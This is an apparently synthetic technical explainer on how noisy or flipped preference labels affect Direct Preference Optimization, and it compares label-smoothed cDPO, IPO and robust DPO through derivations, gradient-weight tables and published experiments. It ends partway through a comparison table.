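# Label smoothing and other uniform loss changes for Direct Preference Optimization with noisy preferences

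## Preference data, wrong labels and the DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one recorded as preferred and the other as rejected, based on the choice of a person or another language model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training that most modern DPO takes its labels from a strong model. He lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, all from the second half of 2025, among the models trained with some form of DPO, though he considers it a way to get a solid model, not the best one.

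Some preference labels are wrong, and the standard DPO loss does not separately account for this. The simplest remedies leave the data unchanged and apply the same change to the loss for every pair. Judging them requires knowing how the loss is derived and how often labels are wrong.

### From comparisons to a loss

Suppose that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden quality score, its reward r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two rewards into the probability that an annotator prefers response 1:

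q = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give q = 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. So an annotator who follows this model will sometimes pick the worse response, and will often do so when the two rewards are close.

The older approach has two stages. Developers fit a reward model to the labels, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high rewards, with a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, which is the model before preference training. The constant β sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the second stage has an exact solution:

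π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference policy and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. Write π_θ for the model in training, y_w for the response recorded as preferred and y_l for the rejected one. What remains is the margin:

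m = β { log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] }

For each response, the log-ratio is its log-probability under the policy being trained minus its log-probability under the reference policy. The margin m is β times the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The model gives the recorded label probability p = σ(m), so the DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(m) = −log p.

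Suppose β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 6 and lowered that of the rejected one by 4. Then m = 0.1 × 10 = 1, p = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With β = 0.5, the same changes would give m = 5 and p = 0.99. A large β keeps the model near the reference policy because the model can fit a label with smaller changes in log-probability.

### The gradient weight and its weakness

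The derivative of the loss −log σ(m) with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), so each pair has a gradient weight of 1 − p. This weight sets how strongly training raises the probability of the response recorded as preferred relative to the rejected one. At the start of training the model equals the reference policy, so every margin is zero and every pair has weight 0.5.

With clean labels this weighting is sensible, because it concentrates training on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without the weight could make the language model degenerate.

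The DPO loss works badly when a label is flipped, meaning that the recorded preference is the reverse of the true one. Flipping a label swaps y_w and y_l, which changes the sign of m and turns p into 1 − p. The table compares the weights for correct and flipped labels, depending on how strongly the model already favours the truly better response.

| Margin in favour of the better response | Weight if the label is correct | Weight if the label is flipped |
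|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

In the last row, the flipped pair has nearly the largest weight possible, about 55 times that of the same pair correctly labelled. The better the model has learned the true ordering, the more strongly the flipped label trains it against that ordering. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) identify this weighting as a way DPO amplifies noise.

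A pair can have a low p because its label is wrong, or because its label is right and the model has the pair in the wrong order. The margin alone cannot distinguish these cases, so ignoring every pair with a low p would also remove the correctly labelled pairs from which the model has most to learn.

### Random flips

The usual mathematical account of wrong labels is the random-flip model, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, set out for preference pairs. An annotator first forms a true preference, following Bradley-Terry with probability q. Then a biased coin reverses the label with probability ε, independently for every pair. The probability of observing a preference for response 1 becomes

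q̃ = (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q) = ε + (1 − 2ε)q

or, more tellingly, q̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(q − ½). Flips shrink every preference towards an even split by the same factor. The flip rate ε has to lie below one half: at one half every q̃ equals 0.5 and the labels carry no information, and above it they point the wrong way on average.

One error rate is enough here, whereas in ordinary classification the rate might differ between classes. Liang and colleagues point out that the order of the two responses in a pair is arbitrary, and that swapping them swaps the class.

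Liang and colleagues prove that plain DPO fits such data best when p equals q̃, not q. If q = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the observed probability q̃ is 0.74, and the fitted margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The better response still comes out ahead, as it does for any ε below one half. With unlimited data, random flips therefore make the model less confident but don't change the ordering. Real datasets are finite, and a large network can memorise individual wrong labels, so the flips can do more damage in practice.

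A uniform modification of the DPO loss applies one formula, with the same constants, to every pair. Two examples are conservative DPO (cDPO), which smooths each label towards its opposite, and robust DPO (rDPO), which corrects the loss for a known flip rate. The gradient weight can still differ between pairs because m differs, but ε is the same for every pair.

### Four kinds of unreliable pair

"Noise" in this literature covers several different things. A mistaken label is one the annotator would change on a second look, having been tired, misread a response or missed a factual error the first time. A near tie is a pair of responses that are about equally good, so the label is close to random however careful the annotator is.

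Annotators can also disagree because they want different things from an answer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response ran to 356 words and the other to 53, and annotators differed over how much detail they wanted. It is hard to say what the "true" label would be. Such pairs can still do harm. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on curating preference data, found that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to rely on spurious features such as text format.

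Finally, an attacker may reverse labels deliberately to corrupt the model, or a researcher may do so to test a defence.

Of these, only the researcher's artificial flips are sure to fit the random-flip model, because a random number generator made them. An attacker chooses which pairs to target, and honest mistakes presumably cluster on difficult pairs. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, distinguish systematic from random variation among annotators because only systematic variation gives a model structure to learn, whereas a loss with a single ε treats both as random.

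The Bradley-Terry model already accounts for near ties. If q = 0.55, 45% of labels will favor the lower-reward response even with no labeling errors. The DPO loss on these labels is minimized at p = 0.55, a margin of only 0.2. The flip rate ε counts only errors beyond this expected disagreement, so setting it to the share of all labels that favor the lower-reward response would correct for near ties twice.

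The rate at which annotators agree is not enough to determine the flip rate ε. Two careful annotators who judge pairs with q = 0.75 agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), even though no labels are flipped. They would agree equally often on pairs so clear-cut that q = 1 if a quarter of the labels were flipped at random.

### How much noise preference data contains

Measured agreement between annotators is low in uncleaned preference data. Zhang and colleagues studied the individual annotations behind two human-labelled datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after pairs with only ties and slight preferences were excluded. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

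They then read a small sample of the divergent pairs by hand. Factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% of disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These shares overlap because a pair could have several causes, but mistakes appear to contribute to fewer disagreements than the other factors do.

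In the preprint *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalyzed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, including disagreements milder than choosing opposite winners. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha treats that rate as a lower bound because pairs on which each group agrees internally are easier to judge.

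If near ties explained most of this disagreement, the groups should differ more often when the two competing models are closely matched. Instead, their majority labels differed at similar rates, on 48.1% of pairs from the most closely matched models and 51.4% of pairs from the most widely separated. This evidence is only suggestive, because a strong model can still give a poor answer to a particular prompt.

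Much higher agreement figures come from filtered data. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for the 40,476 pairs in the dataset of the same name. They collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three were still far apart. They also averaged and rounded the remaining scores, so a split between "slightly better" and "slightly worse" could become a tie. They excluded those ties when they trained reward models.

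Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious labels, on five datasets. It flagged 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% of HelpSteer, 6.09% of UltraFeedback, 38.97% of HH-RLHF and 47.77% of SHP. Their method scores responses one at a time, and they report no human check of the flags. In HH-RLHF a response is chosen or rejected only relative to its partner, so a tool that scores each response alone will struggle to judge its label. The two large figures probably reflect how hard those labels are to predict more than how many are wrong.

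### What 10 more points of noise cost

Papers on robust DPO often state that 20 to 40% of preference data is noisy, and that a 10-point increase in noise can lower the win rate (the share of comparisons that the trained model wins) by 30%. Both claims come from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). The 20 to 40% range summarises earlier reports, including a finding that 19 to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences on the MT-Bench question set were noisy. The loss in win rate comes from the paper's own experiment.

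The researchers worked on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering in dialogue. A small language model (T5-Large, 770 million parameters) wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these at random into four pairs. An 11-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, the gold model, determined the correct label for each pair. The researchers then corrupted between 5 and 50% of the labels and trained with DPO at β = 0.5. The win rate was the share of test prompts on which the gold model scored the trained model's response above the response from the model before DPO.

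Below 30% noise, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The well-known 30% figure therefore applies to high noise rates, and it is a drop in percentage points. Liang and colleagues repeat it as a 10% increase in noise that may bring a 30% decrease in win rate, without mentioning the noise rates at which this happens. At 45% noise the trained model still won more than half of its comparisons, and training did harm only at 50%.

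The shape fits the random-flip formula. Going from 10 to 20% flips reduces the factor 1 − 2ε from 0.8 to 0.6, while going from 40 to 50% reduces it from 0.2 to 0. The exact numbers are less likely to hold in other settings. The model was small even for 2024, and because the gold model both produced the labels and scored the results, the win rate measures agreement with that model, not with people.

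The setup also helps explain the 20 to 40% range. Gao and colleagues corrupted labels in three ways: random flips, random error in the reward scores, and Bradley-Terry sampling, in which the annotator prefers response 1 with probability σ((r₁ − r₂)/γ). A larger γ means noisier labels, and γ = 1 is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. On the summaries, γ = 0.9 gave 20% noise and 1.25 gave 25%. On the dialogues, 0.75 gave 25% and 1.06 gave 30%. So if the gold rewards are on the right scale, an annotator who follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry model exactly would count as 20 to 30% noisy on these pairs, even with a flip rate of zero. A good part of the noise that papers cite could therefore come from near ties alone.

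At equal noise rates, the three kinds of corruption did similar damage, but filtering helped against only two of them. Keeping only pairs in which the gold model gave one response at least an 80% chance of winning improved results under Bradley-Terry sampling and under reward error, even though it removed more than half of the data. Filtering did not help against random flips, because it selected pairs by how far apart the two responses were, and random flips are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. A larger β and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) generally failed to help against any of the three.

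## Conservative DPO: smoothing the preference label

Conservative DPO (cDPO) is the simplest of the uniform modifications. It borrows label smoothing from image classification, treating each recorded label as probably rather than certainly correct. This adds one hyperparameter, ε, and one term to the loss.

### Label smoothing in classification

A classifier normally trains on hard labels, with a target probability of 1 for the recorded class and 0 for all others. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the recorded class. Raising that probability always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing a large network toward greater confidence.

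For the Inception image classifier, Szegedy and colleagues (2016) moved a small share of the target probability from the recorded class to the others. With two classes and a share of 0.1, the targets become 0.9 and 0.1. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) examined when label smoothing helps, and later papers cite them for the claim that it reduces overconfidence and overfitting.

*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact effect of smoothing in a simple case, a linear model fitted by least squares to labels of +1 and −1. Smoothing with strength α multiplies every label by 1 − α, and the best-fitting weights shrink by the same factor. Every prediction moves towards zero but keeps its sign, so the classifier becomes less confident but still assigns every example to the same class.

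This result doesn't hold exactly for a neural network with a logarithmic loss, but it is still a good first guess for preference training, where smoothing should shrink the margins and mostly preserve their order.

### The loss and its gradient weight

Eric Mitchell, one of the authors of the original DPO paper, applied the idea to preference pairs in a 2023 note, *A note on DPO with noisy preferences and relationship to IPO*. Each recorded label counts as right with weight 1 − ε and as wrong with weight ε. In the notation used here, the loss that Chowdhury and colleagues attribute to him is

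L = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

PyTorch's DPO code contains these same two terms, so developers can turn on smoothing by setting ε, named "label_smoothing" in the code. Setting it to zero gives plain DPO.

The loss has a simpler form. Because σ(−m) = e^(−m) σ(m), the term −log σ(−m) equals −log σ(m) + m. Substituting this gives

L = −log σ(m) + εm

cDPO is plain DPO plus a linear penalty on the margin. The penalty's slope is ε for every pair, regardless of the current margin.

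Differentiating the loss with respect to the margin m gives the gradient weight 1 − p − ε, which is the DPO weight minus ε. This weight is zero at p = 1 − ε and negative for larger p, where training lowers the margin. With ε = 0.1, a pair's weight starts at 0.40 instead of 0.50 and reaches zero when the model gives the pair's label a probability of 0.9.

Subtracting the same amount from every weight does little to reduce the influence of flipped labels. When the model already favours the truly better response by a margin of 2, plain DPO weights a flipped label about 7 times as heavily as a correct one (0.88 against 0.12). With ε = 0.1, the weights become 0.78 and 0.02, and the ratio rises to about 41 because the subtraction removes about a ninth of the flipped label's weight but more than four fifths of the correct label's.

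The cDPO formula can't upweight correct preferences and downweight incorrect ones, because nothing in it distinguishes a correct label from a flipped one. Among pairs that the model has mostly learned, flipped labels actually get a larger share of the total weight than under standard DPO. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025), which discusses cDPO for training models on long chains of reasoning, is therefore wrong to describe the method as upweighting correct preferences and downweighting incorrect ones. Any benefit must come from something else, and the obvious candidate is the point at which the weight reaches zero.

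### A pair with only one label

Suppose a pair has one label and the model can fit it without affecting any other pair. The DPO loss is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.007 at a margin of 5 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) centred their criticism of DPO on this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. A preference probability q corresponds to a reward gap of log[q/(1 − q)], and the best policy changes the log-ratio difference by that gap divided by β. If q = 1, the gap is infinite and stays infinite when divided by β, so the best policy gives the rejected response a probability of zero however large β is. More generally, the reference policy constrains the best policy less as preferences approach certainty.

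Real preferences are rarely certain, but the loss depends on the recorded labels, and with few labels per pair, the recorded share of annotators who prefer a given response is often 0 or 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference probability of 0.8. Three annotators will all choose the better response 51% of the time, and a single annotator always produces a share of 0 or 1. The problem is worse for language models because the number of possible responses is enormous, so a typical response appears in very few pairs and a rejected one may never win a comparison in the data.

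They argue that the older two-stage method is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, which makes it underfit and keeps its rewards finite even when the labels are unanimous. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

The supporting experiments are tiny. In one, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used three possible responses, a, b and c, with one label for each pair: a over b, b over c and a over c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all its probability on a for every value of β they tried. They did not test DPO on a language model, and leave that to future work.

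Under cDPO the same isolated pair has a finite best margin, which follows from setting the gradient weight to zero:

m = ln[(1 − ε)/ε]

With ε = 0.1, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.33 at a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2, then rises to 0.51 at a margin of 5 and 1.00 at a margin of 10. The margin at the minimum shrinks as ε grows, from 4.6 at ε = 0.01 to 1.4 at ε = 0.2 and 0.4 at ε = 0.4.

With a finite margin, β again controls how far the policy moves from the reference model. At β = 0.1, a margin of 2.2 corresponds to a log-ratio difference of about 22, and doubling β halves that to 11. A difference of 22 multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about 3.6 billion. But log-probabilities add up over tokens, so responses of a few hundred tokens can reach that total through small changes at each token.

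If the single label is flipped, cDPO still drives the margin to 2.2, but in the wrong direction. The model learns the wrong ordering and gives the worse response a 90% chance of being preferred. Smoothing does limit the damage, since plain DPO would have pushed that probability towards 100%.

The stopping point also fixes only the difference between the two log-ratios. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, point out that this leaves one equation for two unknown probabilities. In their example, β = 1, ε = 1/11, and the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01. The target requires the preferred response to be 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy it, and so do 0.004 and 0.0002. With the second pair, the preferred response is a fifth as likely as it was before training, so label smoothing does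 not prevent its probability from falling.

The longer training runs, the more the infinite margin matters in practice. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, argue for analysing a finite number of steps, because language models usually aren't trained to convergence, as most analyses assume. Developers also stop early to limit overfitting. If a run ends while most margins are still below 2.2, few pairs reach the point where cDPO with ε = 0.1 starts to lower their margins, and its main effect is to shrink the gradient that raises them. At the start of training, that gradient is 20% smaller than DPO's for ε = 0.1 and 80% smaller for ε = 0.4.

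### IPO, a squared loss with its own finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a different remedy for DPO's overfitting, identity preference optimisation (IPO). They attribute the overfitting to the term log[q/(1 − q)], which has no upper limit. IPO instead maximises the preference probability itself, minus β times the divergence from the reference policy. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect.

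To turn this into a loss, write h for the log-ratio difference between the two responses, so that m = βh. IPO counts each pair once in each order. With the preferred response first, the target for h is 1/β, and with the rejected response first the target is 0. Adding the two squared errors gives, up to a constant, a single square with its minimum halfway between:

L_IPO = (h − 1/(2β))²

Multiplying by β² turns this into (m − ½)², so IPO has the same target margin of ½, or p = 0.62, for every pair at every β. At β = 0.1, the target log-ratio difference is 5, compared with about 22 for cDPO with ε = 0.1.

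For example, suppose there are only two possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and every label favours the same one. DPO drives the favoured response's probability to 1 at any β. IPO stops at 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.51 for β = 10, while cDPO with ε = 0.1 stops at 0.90 and 0.55. Both IPO and cDPO approach the reference policy as β grows.

Asadi and colleagues describe IPO as a form of label smoothing. Its target probability for the recorded label is σ(½) ≈ 0.62, and its loss is the squared difference between the model's log-odds and the target's. In their interpretation, the soft target is enough to keep the reference policy relevant, without the squared loss. IPO's target matches that of cDPO with ε of about 0.38, which is heavy smoothing.

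Two losses with the same target can behave very differently away from it. The table gives the push on a pair's margin relative to the push at the start of training. Negative numbers mean training lowers the margin.

| Margin for the recorded label | DPO | cDPO, ε = 0.1 | cDPO, ε ≈ 0.38 | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 9 |
| −2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | −2.1 | −3 |
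| 4 | 0.04 | −0.2 | −2.9 | −7 |

Once the model has learned the true ordering, pairs with flipped labels fall in the top row. DPO pushes on such a pair twice as hard as at the start, and IPO nine times as hard. As the disagreement grows, the push levels off under DPO and cDPO, but under IPO it keeps growing in proportion to the distance from the target. IPO is therefore a reasonable remedy for overfitting but a doubtful one for flipped labels, though both problems are called noisy preferences.

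Tang, Guo and colleagues place DPO and IPO in one family of losses, each a convex function of the margin, and show that the choice of function determines how the method regularises. The cDPO loss is also convex, because it adds a linear term to the convex DPO loss. The slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right, so the push towards the recorded label cannot weaken as the model's disagreement with it grows. This is a drawback when the label is wrong, and only a non-convex loss can avoid it.

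### Noise correction or regulariser?

Two common justifications for cDPO are that it approximately corrects for random label flips and that it limits overconfidence. These lead to different expectations, so it is worth checking which one the algebra supports.

The noise-correction argument, as Chowdhury and colleagues set it out, starts from the random-flip model, under which the language model gives a label as recorded the probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). The exact likelihood loss is the negative logarithm of that number. Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, and so

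−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)] ≤ −(1 − ε) log p − ε log(1 − p)

The right-hand side is the cDPO loss, which is therefore an upper bound on the exact noisy-likelihood loss. Lowering an upper bound can be a sensible way to lower the loss it bounds, but this works well only if the bound is tight where it matters. The next table compares the two losses for ε = 0.1.

| Margin for the recorded label | Noisy-likelihood loss | cDPO loss |
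|---|---|---|
| −10 | 2.30 | 9.00 |
| −5 | 2.25 | 4.51 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2.2 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

The cDPO loss and the exact loss are equal at a margin of zero, where every pair starts, and the gap between them grows without limit in both directions. For a single label, the exact loss has no finite minimum, just like plain DPO, so cDPO's stopping point at 2.2 comes from the gap between the bound and the likelihood. At large negative margins, the exact loss levels off at ln 10, or 2.30, because under the random-flip model a strong disagreement with a label is good evidence that the label is flipped. These two properties are how the exact loss accounts for flips. The cDPO loss is a valid bound but has neither property, and at large negative margins it keeps rising almost as steeply as DPO's.

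Training with cDPO is on average the same as flipping a random fraction ε of the recorded labels, on top of any that are already wrong, and then training with plain DPO. After the flips, a pair contributes −log σ(m) with probability 1 − ε and −log σ(−m) with probability ε, so its average loss is exactly the cDPO loss.

Smoothing is an odd way to correct for noise, because the flips in the data already shrink the preferences towards an even split and smoothing shrinks them further. With many labels per pair, cDPO therefore ends up further from the true preference probability than plain DPO does, and robust DPO removes this bias.

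Conservative DPO (cDPO) also makes sense as a regulariser. Its loss equals plain DPO with weight 1 − 2ε plus, with weight 2ε, the loss for a label chosen by a fair coin toss. The coin-toss term is smallest at p = 0.5, so it pulls every pair towards indifference, and it has the most effect on pairs whose large margins rest on a single label. Its weight depends only on ε, so cDPO penalises a unanimous verdict and a near tie in the same way. *DPO-PRO* (2025) is more selective and amounts to a regularised DPO that penalises overconfidence where the preference signal is weak.

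A target of 1 − ε is also the right belief about a label in one situation: one response in every pair is clearly better, the model has no prior information about which one, and nothing learned from other pairs bears on the question. A single label with flip rate ε then gives a probability of exactly 1 − ε that the recorded preference is true. The last condition fails for a useful language model, because it generalises from one pair to others like it. Once a thousand similar pairs support the same ordering, the belief should move well past 1 − ε, but the cDPO loss still pulls it back.

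On balance, the mathematics supports reading label smoothing as a regulariser. If that is right, smoothing should improve the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy more than it improves the ordering of responses. Hanselle and colleagues ran a relevant test, though with a reward model rather than DPO. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the helpfulness half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and evaluated it on the harmlessness half. Without smoothing, it misordered 49.0% of pairs and had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.081. Smoothing tuned on helpfulness data reduced these to 48.0% and 0.067, and smoothing tuned on part of the harmlessness data reduced them to 46.4% and 0.024.

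Calibration improved much more than ordering, as predicted. This is weak support for the prediction, because a model that misorders 49% of pairs is close to guessing, and almost anything that lowers its confidence will improve its calibration.

### How cDPO performs in training

Most developers want better responses from DPO, not better calibration, and Chowdhury and colleagues report poor results for cDPO on response quality.

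Their controlled test used film reviews. GPT-2 Large, a small language model, wrote four continuations for the opening of each review. A sentiment classifier gave more positive reviews higher scores, and these scores served as the true reward. The researchers kept only pairs with clearly different scores, which left 10,000 pairs for training, and then flipped 40% of the preference labels at random.

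After 1,000 training steps, plain DPO on the noisy labels reached a mean reward of 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. DPO on clean labels reached 0.99. Smoothing made training steadier, with cDPO staying between 0.82 and 0.84 throughout, while DPO's reward on the noisy labels fell from 0.93 at 200 steps to 0.72 at 400, then rose to 0.88. cDPO was ahead at 400 steps, so which method looked better depended on when training stopped.

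The low plateau is roughly what the stopping point implies. Assuming cDPO ran with ε equal to the injected flip rate of 0.4, the margin for an isolated pair stops at 0.41, or lower if the model pools evidence from similar reviews. This keeps the model close to the reference policy, whether the labels are right or wrong. IPO, with its target of 0.5, scored nearly the same. The results table gives the spread of rewards among the generated reviews but not the variation between training runs, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.88 could be partly due to chance.

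Chowdhury and colleagues also trained models on Anthropic's dialogue data and measured how much each method raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses, relative to the model before preference training. With GPT-2 Large, the improvement was 22.2% for DPO and 18.3% for cDPO with ε = 0.1. With the larger Llama-2-7B, it was 45.8% and 39.2%. Smoothing reduced the improvement in both cases, even at a modest ε. The researchers were promoting a competing method, which is a reason for some caution, but DPO and cDPO were both baselines, so they had no obvious interest in which of the two did better.

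*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) offers an explanation for results like these. It reports that cDPO fits the distribution of preferences accurately but puts its mode, the response it makes most likely, in a region of low reward. Fitting a preference probability and writing good responses are separate goals. If annotators prefer one response 70% of the time, a model that reproduces the 70% has fitted the data perfectly, but its users would be better off always getting the preferred response. Plain DPO's overconfidence shifts probability toward the preferred response, which helps when the label is right.

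Smoothing did better in the older two-stage method, in which a reward model is trained first and then used for reinforcement learning. Chowdhury and colleagues also tested this method on the film reviews with 40% flips, and the mean reward was 0.78 with the ordinary reward-model loss and 0.87 with the smoothed loss. One possible reason is that a separate reward model only has to rank responses correctly for reinforcement learning to find the good ones, so smaller reward gaps do less harm there than in DPO, where the margin directly limits how far the model may move. One comparison on one task can't confirm this explanation, but it suggests that good results with smoothed reward models are not evidence for cDPO.

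## Robust DPO: correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Random flips make preference data look less certain, and label smoothing makes DPO less confident still. Chowdhury and colleagues proposed Robust DPO (rDPO), which corrects in the opposite direction. It assumes the flip rate ε is known and uses a loss whose average over the flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels.

### Deriving the loss

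Robust DPO (rDPO) extends a result from binary classification to preference pairs. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan et al., 2013) showed that if you know the flip rates, you can convert a loss for clean labels into a loss for noisy labels with the same expected value.

Write ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the DPO loss, and let m be the margin in favour of the response that the annotator truly preferred. If the label is correct, DPO computes ℓ(m). If the label is flipped, it computes ℓ(−m). The aim is a new loss L whose average over the two cases is the clean loss:

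(1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m) = ℓ(m)

This must hold for every margin, so it must also hold when −m replaces m:

εL(m) + (1 − ε)L(−m) = ℓ(−m)

These are two linear equations in two unknowns, L(m) and L(−m). Multiply the upper one by 1 − ε and the lower one by ε, then subtract. The terms in L(−m) cancel, and since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, what remains is the rDPO loss:

L(m) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

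Putting this back into the average confirms the result. The correct label contributes (1 − ε)²ℓ(m) − ε(1 − ε)ℓ(−m), the flipped label contributes ε(1 − ε)ℓ(−m) − ε²ℓ(m), and both are divided by 1 − 2ε. The ℓ(−m) terms cancel, and the remaining terms add up to ℓ(m).

The identity ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, which simplified the cDPO loss, works here too:

L(m) = −log σ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε)

cDPO adds εm to the DPO loss, while rDPO subtracts εm/(1 − 2ε). The rDPO gradient weight is therefore 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε), the DPO weight plus a constant. That constant is 0.125 at ε = 0.1, 0.33 at ε = 0.2 and 2 at ε = 0.4.

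### Why a linear term is enough

A flip changes the DPO loss from ℓ(m) to ℓ(m) + m. Flips happen with probability ε, so they add εm to the average loss. rDPO adds the term −εm/(1 − 2ε), which changes sign when the label flips. The average of this term is −(1 − 2ε) × εm/(1 − 2ε) = −εm, which cancels the εm added by flips.

There is a more general reason. According to *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (2016), label noise affects only the linear, odd part of a loss. For DPO the split is

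ℓ(m) = E(m) − m/2, where E(m) = [ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m)]/2

E(m) is the coin-toss loss from the discussion of cDPO, so it does not depend on which response the annotator chose. The label affects the loss only through the term −m/2, which pushes the margin up.

DPO, cDPO and rDPO all have the form E(m) − k·m/2, where k is 1 for DPO, 1 − 2ε for cDPO and 1/(1 − 2ε) for rDPO. Random flips multiply the average of the linear term by 1 − 2ε in all three losses. The effective multiplier is therefore 1 − 2ε for DPO, (1 − 2ε)² for cDPO and 1 for rDPO, the same as for DPO on clean data.

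### With many labels per pair

In the earlier example, q = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, so flips reduce the observed share q̃ to 0.74. If the pair has enough labels to make sampling error negligible, each loss is minimized at a different probability.

| Loss | Calculation | Fitted probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | q̃ | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| cDPO | 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 | 0.644 | 0.59 |
| rDPO | (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 | 0.90 | 2.20 |

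Only rDPO recovers the true probability. The model still ranks response 1 higher under all three losses, so with unlimited data the correction affects only how far the model moves from the reference policy.

The rDPO formula (q̃ − ε)/(1 − 2ε) gives a probability below 1 only if the observed share is below 1 − ε, here 0.8. The expected share meets this condition whenever q is below 1, but the share in a finite sample may not. With ten labels on this pair, there is about a 50% chance that eight or more favour response 1. The formula then gives 1 or more, and no finite margin minimises the loss. With 100 labels, the chance of a share of 0.8 or more is still about 10%.

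### With one label per pair

Most preference datasets have a single label per pair, or a handful that the developers merge into one. If the model can fit such a pair without affecting other pairs, the rDPO loss has no lower bound. At ε = 0.1, the loss is −1.25 at a margin of 10 and −12.5 at a margin of 100. At ε = 0.4, it is −20 at a margin of 10.

DPO's push on such a pair shrinks toward zero as the margin grows, whereas rDPO's never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε). At a margin of 5 and ε = 0.1, rDPO's push is 0.13, about 20 times DPO's 0.007. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' criticism about overfitting therefore applies more strongly to rDPO.

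A flipped label also pushes harder than it would under DPO. The next table shows the weights for ε = 0.1 and a pair on which the model already favours the truly better response by a margin of 2, assuming that unflipped labels always favour that response. The last column is the average push towards the better response, which is 0.9 times the weight of a correct label minus 0.1 times the weight of a flipped one. On clean labels, DPO's push would be 0.12.

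| Loss | Weight if the label is correct | Weight if the label is flipped | Average push with 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| cDPO | 0.02 | 0.78 | −0.06 |
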